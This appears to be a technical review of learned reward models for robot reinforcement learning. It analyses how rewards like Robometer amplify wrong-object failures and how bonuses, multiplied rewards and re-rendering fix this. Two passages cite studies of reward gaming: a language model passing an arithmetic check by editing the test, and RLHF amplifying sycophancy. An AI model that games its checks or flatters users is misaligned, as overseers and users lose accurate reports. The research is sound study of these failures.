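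Large pretrained policies make this kind of error too. *InstructMove* (2026) examines 18 episodes in which the vision-language-action policy π0.5 failed to reach the object named in the instruction. In most of them, it picked up another object, usually one that resembled the target in colour, shape or use. A learned reward that scores such executions highly could therefore amplify this error from the start of training.

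### Why accuracy and rising success miss the problem

Before training, practitioners usually check whether the reward model can separate recorded successes from failures. Some evidence supports relying on this check. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of policies trained with that model.

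Robometer passes this check on the drawer task. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On the starting policy's executions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was only 0.539. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N$$

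Here $A_W$ is the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures, $A_N$ is the AUROC against all other failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, so $\lambda$ is 0.17 and the overall AUROC is $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

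The other common check is whether the success rate rises during training. It did, because training turned some ordinary failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded executions with altered instructions to find out why Robometer scores the wrong drawer so highly. When the instruction was changed to "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to about 0.01, so the model uses the instruction. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, executions that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, and the original wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the top drawer, averaged 0.602. The model recognizes a drawer-opening task but doesn't distinguish which drawer the instruction means.

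Liang and colleagues did include mismatched instructions when training Robometer. They paired videos with instructions from other tasks and trained the model to predict zero progress for them. However, a model can often reject a video of a different task from the type of action alone, without checking which object the robot moved. Luo and colleagues recommend adding negative examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, makes the general point that a success judgement can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover.

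The gap between overall accuracy and finer judgements also appears beyond the drawer task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 35 manipulation tasks and found that models good at separating successes from failures often had weaknesses in judging the details of an execution. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise concludes that, for language models, accuracy alone can fail to show how much a policy will exploit a reward.

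### Which outcomes become more frequent

Training on a reward shifts a policy towards executions that score well, and a simplified model of this shift predicts which outcomes will grow. Suppose that training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's distribution of executions differs from the old one. A large $\beta$ means weak optimization, which keeps the policy close to where it started. This objective has a known solution, in which the probability of each execution $\tau$ is

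$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

Each execution becomes more or less likely by a factor that increases with its reward. Adding up all executions with the same outcome $c$, such as a wrong-object failure, gives the new frequency of that outcome:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

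When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward of executions with outcome $c$ and $\bar r$ is the mean reward of all executions. Under weak optimization, then, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the overall mean.

On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With $\beta = 2$, the formula predicts that successes will rise from 17.2% to 20.0% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 16.1%, while other failures fall from 68.7% to 63.9%. Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score lower than successes, because they still score above the overall mean, which the many low-scoring failures pull down.

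Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They sorted prompts by whether a reward model gave agreement a higher mean score than correction. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then increased agreement on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean score and reduced it on the rest.

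The overall mean is the right comparison only if a wrong-object failure can take the place of any other execution. In the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the main trade-off was between stacking the decoy and stacking the target. Decoy stacks therefore become more common if they score higher than target stacks. In the placement where they rose to 69%, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. After the cubes were swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73. Comparing decoy stacks with the overall mean of 0.34 in that second placement would have wrongly predicted an increase. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing which behaviours the policy trades against each other. Luo and colleagues found this out by checking whether the policy's choice of position changed when the cubes swapped places.

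Under strong optimization, a learned reward's highest scores matter more than its mean scores. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. In two drawer runs with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts with one another, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and from 14 to 53. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. By this stage the problem is visible in the success rate, but the policy already opens the wrong drawer most of the time.

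### The four-step check

The rule needs only executions of the initial policy, so a practitioner can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Sort the resulting executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Compute the score that the candidate reward gives to each one.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make wrong-object failures more frequent.

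Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label executions from the objects' positions, and on a real robot a person can label them by watching the videos.

The table shows the check's results in nine studies. The comparison mean is taken over all executions in the drawer task and over target stacks in the stacking task. The re-rendered reward is a fix described below.

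| Task and reward | Wrong-object mean | Comparison mean | Predicted increase | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's per-step formula | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
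| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, first placement, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, first placement with red and blue decoys, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, first placement, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held, if a rise counts as an increase only when it exceeds the change under a true reward. The rise from 14% to 16% in the fifth row doesn't count, because training on true completion produced the same change. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. They made the other two, for the drawer studies that used Robometer's success probability, afterwards. The nine studies cover only two tasks, however, and eight of them use some version of Robometer.

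The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial executions to match the reward gain in training. For the first drawer study, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, close to the measured 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, the same method predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 15.5. Reweighting can only change the proportions of behaviours the initial policy already shows, whereas fine-tuning can also create new ones.

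For the same reason, the check cannot evaluate a failure that the initial policy never makes. If the failure is rare, precision is limited by how many times it occurs rather than by the total number of executions. The 120 trials of the starting policy on the real robot contained 10 wrong-object failures. These averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials. That gap was clear even from 10 videos, but a smaller one would have required more videos.

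If the check predicts an increase, the reward itself has to change, because training more gently only delays the increase. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score that an execution received when the instruction named the other drawer. This made the ranking worse because the model gave successes a high score under that instruction too.

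### How large a success bonus stops the increase

One possible change is to add a true success reward. Luo and colleagues did not train on such a sum, so the following calculation is new, but it applies their rule to their published averages. Each execution receives its learned score once, plus a bonus $b$ if it succeeds. In the notation of the weighted sum, $b = B/w$, the success bonus per unit of dense reward.

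Wrong-object failures never receive the bonus, so their mean stays at $\bar r_W$. The overall mean rises by $b\,p_S$, where $p_S$ is the initial success rate. Wrong-object failures stop growing once the overall mean exceeds theirs:

$$\bar r_W < \bar r + b\,p_S \quad\Rightarrow\quad b > \frac{\bar r_W - \bar r}{p_S}$$

For the first drawer study, this gives $b > (0.61 - 0.32)/0.172 \approx 1.7$. With a success bonus $B$ of 1, the weight on the learned score must be below about 0.6.

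The required bonus varies with the reward model and the policy. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the second starting policy and 0.9 for RoboReward-8B. On the real robot it gives about 4.5, because the policy succeeded less often there and the gap in scores was wider. In the first stacking placement, a bonus of 0.12 would be enough, because wrong-object stacks compete only with target stacks, and every target stack receives the full bonus.

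A low success rate is the main difficulty. If the drawer scores were the same but the initial success rate were 2%, the bonus would have to exceed 14. At a success rate of zero, no bonus helps, because no execution receives it.

A reward can prevent loitering and still fail this test. Fang and colleagues capped the dense total at the size of the success bonus, which corresponds to $b = 1$ for a score averaged over the episode. If such a score separated the outcomes as Robometer's final score did on the drawer task, $b = 1$ would be below the required 1.7.

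The threshold of 1.7 is a first-order result, so it describes only the beginning of training. With a smaller bonus, wrong-object failures may increase at first and then decline as successes replace them. If every execution receives the mean score for its outcome, these failures peak at about 14.4% for $b = 1$ and 16% for $b = 0.5$ under the exact formula, up from 14.1%. In that case, a bonus somewhat below the threshold would do little harm. But real scores vary within each outcome, and a training run can stop before the decline begins.

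The figure also applies only to a score that the robot receives once per episode. With a reward at every step, the gap between outcomes is measured in total dense reward and can be much larger. Robometer's per-step formula gives returns over a 301-point range, which Luo and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 1. The gap of 0.07 in the table is therefore about 21 points of return, which would require a bonus of about 120. Because the published means are rounded, the required bonus could be anywhere between about 105 and 140. Discounting would also change it.

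Where a simulator can label wrong-object failures, the designer can penalize them directly. On the drawer task, subtracting about 0.34 from each such failure would be enough to first order, whereas a success bonus would need to be 1.7. The penalty can be smaller because it lowers the mean reward of the wrong-object failures instead of raising the mean of the other episodes, and it works even if the policy never succeeds. Shapira and colleagues derived the exact minimum penalty for any strength of optimization. The penalty deters only the failure that the designer has thought to label.

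### Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them

The designer can also multiply the learned score by a measure of success. The reward is then high only when both are high, and the designer has no weight to choose. If the measure of success is always correct, wrong-object failures receive zero reward and cannot score above the mean.

Luo and colleagues tried this with the second starting policy. They measured success with a verifier, a small classifier trained on simulator labels to predict success from the policy's camera images. It scored wrong-object failures 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for all executions, so the check predicted no increase in these failures. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

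| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplication solved the problem, but the verifier did just as well without Robometer. The verifier needed 384 labelled executions, some from policies trained on learned rewards in earlier development runs. Someone with that many labels may not need the learned score for this task.

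*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, helps clarify when multiplication matters. It combined an automatic test of correctness with a model that estimated how closely an answer resembled the example solutions. On an arithmetic task, the language model could cheat by editing the test. With a sum, a cheating answer still earned the reward for passing. With a product, its reward fell to almost nothing once the second model learned to recognize cheating. On a bug-fixing task without this loophole, adding and multiplying worked about equally well. Because a product is small when either factor is close to zero, the learned score can correct errors in the success test, as it did on the arithmetic task, and the verifier can correct errors in the learned score, as it did in the drawer task.

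A sum can have a similar effect if the designer transforms each reward first. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a sum as a logical AND, meaning that an answer has to do well on both rewards.

If the success signal is exactly zero for every failure, multiplying the learned score by it produces a reward as sparse as the success signal, and the learned score gives the robot no guidance until its first success. A verifier that outputs probabilities partly avoids this, because a near miss can still receive a higher reward than aimless motion. Multiplying is therefore better suited to fine-tuning a policy that already succeeds sometimes than to training from scratch.

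### Removing the credit for moving the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each simulated execution, they restored the simulator to the moment of each video frame and moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their starting positions, leaving the robot and the named object where they were. They rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the new video showed its arm moving in front of a drawer that never opened.

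On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the first stacking placement, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real robot, drawer policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original score.

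Two controls support the explanation. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the frames without moving any objects back, wrong-object failures increased as before. They also tried a simpler rule that set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, success fell from 88 to 25 episodes out of 512, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successful episodes.

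Re-rendering requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in each instruction. It also addresses only one kind of false positive. If the model gives a high score to a robot that moves the correct cube to the wrong place, resetting the other objects won't change that score.

### What to log during training

The check tests only the initial policy, so the designer still has to watch for failures that appear later in training. The most important number to track is the true success rate, measured by the simulator or a person rather than by the reward model under test. The dense return should be plotted separately from the success bonus, because either can raise the total.

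A rising dense return is not enough to tell what the robot has learned. With the second starting policy, Robometer's mean score rose by 0.061 after training on Robometer and by 0.056 after training on true completion, but wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points in the first case and fell by 1.6 points in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels for the types of failure. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that every policy evaluation report the types of failure and how often each occurs.

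Contact with the wrong object is also worth counting in successful episodes. In the first drawer study, the share of all executions that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points under Robometer, while wrong-object failures alone rose by 10.9 points. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a similar measure, the distractor grasp rate, as the proportion of grasp attempts aimed at an invalid object.

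Measuring skill and object choice separately helps to locate a problem. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports how often a policy reaches the correct object and how often it grasps any object. When objects appeared in regions where the policy had not seen them in training, success fell from 44% to 0%. The rate of reaching the correct object also collapsed, but the policy still grasped something in some of the trials. From the success curve alone, it would have seemed that the policy had lost the ability to grasp.

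A large change can go undetected in a small sample. In an early real-robot test with 40 trials per policy, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the designer saves the learned score and outcome label for each evaluation episode, they can calculate the mean scores and success rate needed to repeat the check and update $b$ at every checkpoint.

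## Choosing a constant weight when training from scratch

The four-step check needs a policy that already attempts the task. A robot learning from scratch starts with a randomly initialized neural network, and its early episodes contain no successes and hardly any recognizable failures to score. The break-even weight still sets an upper limit on $w$, but the designer can learn only from training runs how far below that limit to set $w$ and whether the learned score will help at all.

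### The sweep

Designers usually choose a constant weight with a sweep, in which they repeat the training with different weights and compare the results. A sound sweep has six steps:

1. Train with the success reward alone, which is the same as $w = 0$.
2. Train with the dense learned reward alone.
3. Estimate the break-even weight and train with four or five weights around it, each three to ten times the one before.
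4. Repeat every setting with at least five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.
5. Measure how quickly the true success rate rises and where it ends.
6. Repeat the best weight and the success-only control with new seeds.

None of the studies described below carried out all six. For the cup example, where the break-even weight was 0.0083, the weights could be 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, with the last two deliberately above break-even. If the robot learns to hover with a weight of 0.03 and to finish the task with a weight of 0.003, the calculation was about right.

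The success-only control shows how much room there is for improvement. Alakuijala and colleagues found that, with a success reward alone, a robot learns the Meta-World handle-pressing task in so few attempts that a better reward can hardly speed it up. This control should include more than one bonus size because, as noted earlier, a larger bonus can help even without a dense term, and that gain could otherwise be mistaken for one from the learned score.

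A control run trained on the dense score alone shows what behavior the score encourages, so the designer knows what to look for in runs that add the score to the sparse reward. Verghese and Atkeson (2026) ran such a test on a real robot in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, although their policies started from imitated demonstrations and not from scratch. One score they tried, VIP, measures closeness to a goal image. After training on VIP alone, success at opening a microwave fell from 45% to an average of 23% over three runs. In one run on a cloth-folding task, the robot skipped the grasp, moved its gripper straight to the far corner of the cloth and stopped there.

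Speed and final success need separate measures, because a weight can help early and do harm later. The number of steps until the robot reaches, say, 80% success is an intuitive measure of speed, but some runs never reach that level. Leaving those runs out makes a weight that works quickly in some runs and fails in others look better than it is. The success rate after a fixed number of steps and the area under the success curve both include every run. The curve should show the success rate of the current policy. In their simulations, Verghese and Atkeson plotted the best checkpoint so far, but a curve of that kind can never fall, so it would hide collapses like those they observed with VIP on the real robot.

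Five seeds per weight give only weak evidence about which weight is better. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed goal, each run ends in a policy that either always succeeds or always fails, so each weight gets a success count from 0 to 5. Suppose one weight succeeds in three runs and another in none. If the two weights were equally good, three successes among the ten runs would all fall to the first weight 1 time in 12. Chance has a larger effect when picking the best of several weights. If five weights each had a 50% chance of success per run, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded in four or more of its five runs. The new seeds in step 6 guard against choosing a weight that was only lucky.

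Fu and colleagues report about 3 hours per run when the policy receives object positions from the simulator, and 6.5 hours when it receives images. Testing two controls and five weights with five seeds each takes 35 runs, which for a single task is about 105 hours with positions or 230 hours with images. A faster plan is to start with two seeds and weights a factor of ten apart, then run the full number of seeds with weights a factor of three apart around the best one.

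### The plain sum in FuRL

Fu and colleagues ran the founding experiment for manipulation. They trained on ten Meta-World tasks for one million steps each, with five seeds and a weight of 0.05. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which also gives the policy a bonus for acting somewhat randomly. The policy received the simulator's state, and only the learned score used camera images. The score came from LIV, an image-text model designed for robot control, in one set of runs and from CLIP in a second. The table gives final success rates in percent.

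| Task | Success reward only | Plain sum, LIV | Plain sum, CLIP | LIV sum with relay | Full FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Open a door | 50 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a puck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
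| Reach a position | 60 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Close a window | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Open a window | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| **Mean** | **37** | **28** | **38** | **54** | **76** |

In the relay runs, a policy trained on the sum of the success reward and the image-text score takes turns controlling the robot with a policy trained on the success reward alone. Full FuRL also corrects the image-text score during training. With the image-text score alone, the mean success rate was 0%.

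The plain sum with LIV did worse than the success reward alone on opening the door, the drawer and the window. It did better only on reaching, by one run out of five. The sum with CLIP had no successful runs on the drawer, where the success reward alone had one, and it had one more successful run on reaching. On the other tasks it did about as well as the success reward. The door result for the success reward must contain an error, since five runs that each score 0 or 100 cannot average 50, but correcting it would move the mean by only one point.

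These differences amount to only a few runs, since a mean of 28% is 14 successes out of 50 and 37% is 18 or 19. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the plain sum with LIV lowers success on average, and better evidence that it doesn't help. In a further control, Fu and colleagues passed LIV's image and text vectors through small untrained networks with random parameters before comparing them. The sum with this scrambled score reached 24%, two successful runs fewer than with the original score. At this weight, LIV's score seems to have contributed little more than a random function of the same images would.

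### Why a small weight can still lead the robot astray

Loitering for a higher return does not explain the failures. Fu and colleagues subtracted 1 from the success reward at every step, so with $c_t$ as the similarity, the robot received

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 + 0.05\,c_t & \text{without success} \\ 0.05\,c_t & \text{with success} \end{cases}$$

A step without success therefore yields at most −0.95, and a step with success at least −0.05. Fu and colleagues do not state whether an episode ends on success, but at their weight of 0.05, finishing yields more reward than loitering whether or not it does. The distinction matters only at much larger weights. If episodes end on success and the loitering pose has a similarity of 0.25, loitering yields more reward than finishing once $w$ exceeds 4, which is 80 times the weight they used.

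The trouble comes earlier, before the robot has succeeded even once. If all episodes without a success have the same length, their returns are

$$G = -\sum_t \gamma^t + w\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$$

The first sum is the same for every such episode, so the ranking of everything the robot has tried so far depends only on the learned score and is the same at $w = 0.05$ as at $w = 0.005$. If the learned score peaks in the wrong place, lowering the weight cannot correct it until the data include a success.

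This matches what the robot did. On the door task, policies trained with the image-text score moved the gripper to where it should be after the door has opened, without touching the handle. On a window task, the gripper approached the window but also missed the handle. Fu and colleagues also scored 50 episodes from a partly trained policy that never succeeded. Some states in those episodes scored at least as high as an expert's final, successful states.

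The relay result is further evidence. It used the same LIV score and the same weight (0.05) as the plain sum, yet mean success rose from 28% to 54%. The main difference was a second policy, trained without the score, which collected part of the data and could find successes where the first policy was stuck. When every weight in a sweep ends at zero success with the gripper in the same wrong place, the designer should look for a better score or better exploration before trying more weights.

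Lowering the weight does have some effect before the first success, because the learning algorithm is imprecise. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant penalties in a long episode add up to about −100. If two behaviours differ by 0.02 in similarity at every step, their returns at $w = 0.05$ differ by about 0.1, so the network that estimates returns has to detect a difference of one part in a thousand. At $w = 0.005$, the difference is one part in ten thousand. Once the weight is so small that estimation errors and SAC's bonus for randomness outweigh the score, training behaves as if the success reward were the only reward.

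Fu and colleagues found that large weights distract the robot and small ones can slow learning. Their sweep covered two tasks, opening a drawer and pressing a button, with a new goal position in each episode. Small weights could also widen the differences between runs, which fits the calculation above. But the sweep used full FuRL, in which relay helps the robot reach its first success and the score improves during training, so it is only indirect evidence about the best weight for a plain sum. Fu and colleagues also say they did little tuning of the method's settings.

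Varying the goal position also changed the baseline. The success reward alone reached 50% across the ten tasks, compared with 57% for relay and 65% for full FuRL, so full FuRL's advantage over the success reward shrank from 39 points to 15. This is probably in part because some goal positions are easy to hit by accident, which gives the robot its first success without any dense reward. Choosing a weight with one fixed goal can therefore lead to overestimating how much the learned score will help in a varied environment.

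### A weighted sum that clearly helped

Alakuijala and colleagues also used SAC on Meta-World, but their plain weighted sum performed much better than the success reward alone. They trained on 25 tasks, chosen because an agent can learn each one within 800,000 steps from the benchmark's handwritten dense reward. They used the normalization and the weights of 1 and 50 described earlier. They trained one version of the score on videos from Meta-World and another on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many real robots. The table gives success rates in percent.

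| Tasks | Success reward only | Sum, score from Meta-World videos | Sum, score from other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easier tasks | 53 ± 6 | 65 ± 5 | 54 ± 6 |
| 13 harder tasks | 62 ± 5 | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 5 |
| All 25 | 58 ± 4 | 78 ± 3 | 63 ± 4 |

The success reward did better on the harder tasks because of when success was measured. Alakuijala and colleagues took each success rate at the point in training where the handwritten reward reaches 98%, which comes sooner on the easier tasks. The table therefore mainly compares learning speed, and a setting that trails at that point may catch up later.

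The gain of 20 points with Meta-World videos is well outside the error margins, but the training data for that score were close to ideal. They included 2,000 successful demonstrations from the same simulator, with 40 of every task on which the policies later trained, and 1,600 failures made by replacing most of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. The second version was trained on 698,000 episodes, but only 0.33% of them showed the type of arm that Meta-World simulates. Its overall gain of 5 points is about as large as the uncertainty. Counting only the tasks that the robot learned with both rewards, it learned 2.1 times as fast on average with the second version, and up to seven times as fast on two of them. Alakuijala and colleagues acknowledge that the score misrepresented a few tasks.

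The weight alone cannot account for the contrast with FuRL's plain sum, because several other things also differed. The scoring model learned from the order of frames in robot videos, it scored the episode so far instead of a single image, and its output was normalized to a known scale. Tasks that were too hard for the handwritten reward were also excluded, whereas every method failed on two of FuRL's ten tasks.

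### Two comparisons from 2026

Zhou and colleagues compared their method, MARVL, with the success reward alone, the plain sum with LIV, relay and full FuRL on eight Meta-World tasks, with five seeds each. MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates than the other learned rewards on all eight tasks. They report that it matched the benchmark's handwritten reward on button pressing and window closing and exceeded it on pushing and door opening. They built on FuRL's code, and they list a weight of 0.05 for all methods and did not vary it.

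The shared weight makes the comparison look more controlled than it is. MARVL passes its similarity score through a steep S-shaped curve with outputs between 0 and 1. At the steepness Zhou and colleagues used, a rise of 0.06 in similarity around the middle of the curve raises the output by about 0.9. At the same $w$, the robot's reward therefore changes about fifteen times as much as it would with the raw similarity. Part of MARVL's advantage could come from this stronger signal, and a sweep of the baselines' weights would have shown whether it does. Unlike the plain sum, MARVL also receives a description and a target image for each stage of a task.

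Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, put the weight on the other term. Their method, VLMeg, uses no reward from the simulator. A general vision-language model, GPT-5.5, looks at one selected image from a promising episode and judges whether the robot has completed the task. The dense term compares the robot's camera images with a generated video of a successful attempt. The reward at step $t$ is

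$$r_t = r_{\text{dense},t} + \lambda R$$

where $R$ is 1 for an episode judged successful and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda = 10$. Every step of a successful episode receives the 10, including those before the success, so a 200-step episode earns 2,000 in total from this term. Averaged over many episodes, the success reward in a given situation is 10 times the proportion of episodes passing through it that succeeded. Early steps thus get direct credit for success, whereas a single bonus at the end reaches them only through the algorithm's estimates of future reward. Late and early successes also pay the same, so this term gives the robot no reason to hurry.

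Liu and colleagues tested VLMeg on twelve Meta-World tasks, with 300,000 training steps for most and a million for an assembly task. The baselines were the progress models RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, plus a version of Robo-Dopamine fine-tuned on three to five videos of successful attempts at each task. VLMeg did best on all twelve tasks. Several baselines succeeded fairly often on less precise tasks, such as closing a door or a drawer. Fine-tuning helped Robo-Dopamine on some tasks but made it worse on closing the door.

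From this, Liu and colleagues argue that vision-language models should detect success rather than estimate progress. They think learned progress scores can work well for fine-tuning pretrained policies but guide training from scratch poorly. The experiment supports this less firmly than the results suggest, because the baselines had neither a separate success reward nor VLMeg's video-based guidance. For every baseline except Robometer, Liu and colleagues also computed the reward only after the episode ended and gave every step the same value. A reward like this doesn't show which movements made progress, which is the main thing a dense reward is supposed to do. Alakuijala and colleagues also trained policies from scratch, and their gains count against the general claim.

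VLMeg's own dense term is also a learned score. In tests on six tasks, the sum of this term and the success judgement did better than either alone, which are the dense-only and success-only controls from the sweep. The success judgement alone was too sparse for efficient learning, and without it the robot could collect a high reward by imitating the arm's motion in the video without moving the object.

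Liu and colleagues also compared three values of $\lambda$ on two tasks. Dividing the whole reward by $\lambda$ turns them into weights on the dense term:

| $\lambda$ | Equivalent $w$ | Opening a faucet | Sliding a plate sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Poor | Slow |
| 10 | 0.1 | Strong | Strong |
| 50 | 0.02 | Strong | Unstable and much worse |

The result for $\lambda = 1$ fits what usually happens when the dense term is too strong. The failure of $\lambda = 50$ on the plate task is harder to interpret. The dense term may have been too weak relative to the success reward to guide learning, or the large rewards may have made training unstable. Running $\lambda = 10$ with the dense term divided by five would distinguish between these explanations, because it has the same reward ratio as $\lambda = 50$ but smaller rewards.

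Liu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on three tasks, with a person intervening when needed. With VLMeg, the success rate rose and interventions became rarer, but the success rate did not improve reliably with RoboReward, which distinguished poorly between near misses and successes.

### Sums that start from a handwritten dense reward

Some studies add a learned score to a reward that is already dense, so their weights don't balance a learned reward against sparse task success. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) adds a CLIP-based score to the handwritten dense rewards of ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot tasks, and trains with PPO. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with the handwritten reward alone. The paper's main example is a four-legged robot walking to a target.

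They compared values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for a coefficient $\beta$ and found 0.1 the most reliable, although elsewhere in the paper they recommend 0.5 as a default. Unlike the weight $w$ in the earlier formulas, $\beta$ multiplies only a bonus for being close to completion, and another part of the learned score enters the reward at full size. More importantly, the handwritten reward guides the robot from the first episode, so the learned score never has to lead it to its first success, the step where FuRL's plain sum went wrong. A value of $\beta$ that works here is therefore not evidence of what would work for a robot whose only other reward is for success.

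Zhang and colleagues recorded both whether the robot succeeded at any time during an episode and whether the task was still complete at the end, which is worth doing in any sweep. A gap between the two measures means that the robot reaches the goal and then undoes its work.

### Why a weight rarely transfers

The table lists the constant weights from the four studies that add a learned score to a success signal.

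| Study | Dense term | Its weight | Success reward | Other settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Similarity, −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 1, with 1 subtracted at every step | Larger and smaller weights on two tasks |
| Alakuijala and colleagues | Normalized video score | 1 | 50 | Three other pairs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Similarity mapped to between 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 1 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Similarity to a generated video | 1 | 10 at every step of a successful episode | 1 and 50 on two tasks |

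As the earlier calculations showed, these weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each score and the number of scores in an episode. In VLMeg, for example, one part of the dense term is the position of the matching frame in the generated video, which can be as high as 250, multiplied by a coefficient from an earlier paper. Without that coefficient, we can't tell whether $\lambda = 10$ is large or small. Zhou and colleagues repeat each action ten times, so their policy makes a tenth as many decisions in the same simulated time.

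A designer can correct for much of this by converting a published weight into a ratio:

$$q = \frac{w\,n\,\Delta}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores in an episode, $\Delta$ is the typical difference in score between useful and useless behaviour, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total success reward in a successful episode. The ratio compares the reward the robot can gain from the score with the reward it can gain from success. For example, if a similarity score has $\Delta = 0.03$ and a progress score has $\Delta = 0.6$, a weight of 0.05 on the first corresponds to 0.0025 on the second, given the same $n$ and $B_{\text{total}}$. The conversion ignores discounting, so it gives only a starting point for a new sweep.

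A correct conversion cannot make up for differences in score quality. Alakuijala and colleagues tested six reward models on six tasks that were absent from the models' Meta-World training videos, using the same normalization and success multiplier of 50 for every model.

| Reward | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 72% |
| LOReL | 59% |
| LIV | 52% |
| RoboCLIP | 50% |
| Success reward only | 41% |
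| Voltron | 29% |
| R3M | 16% |

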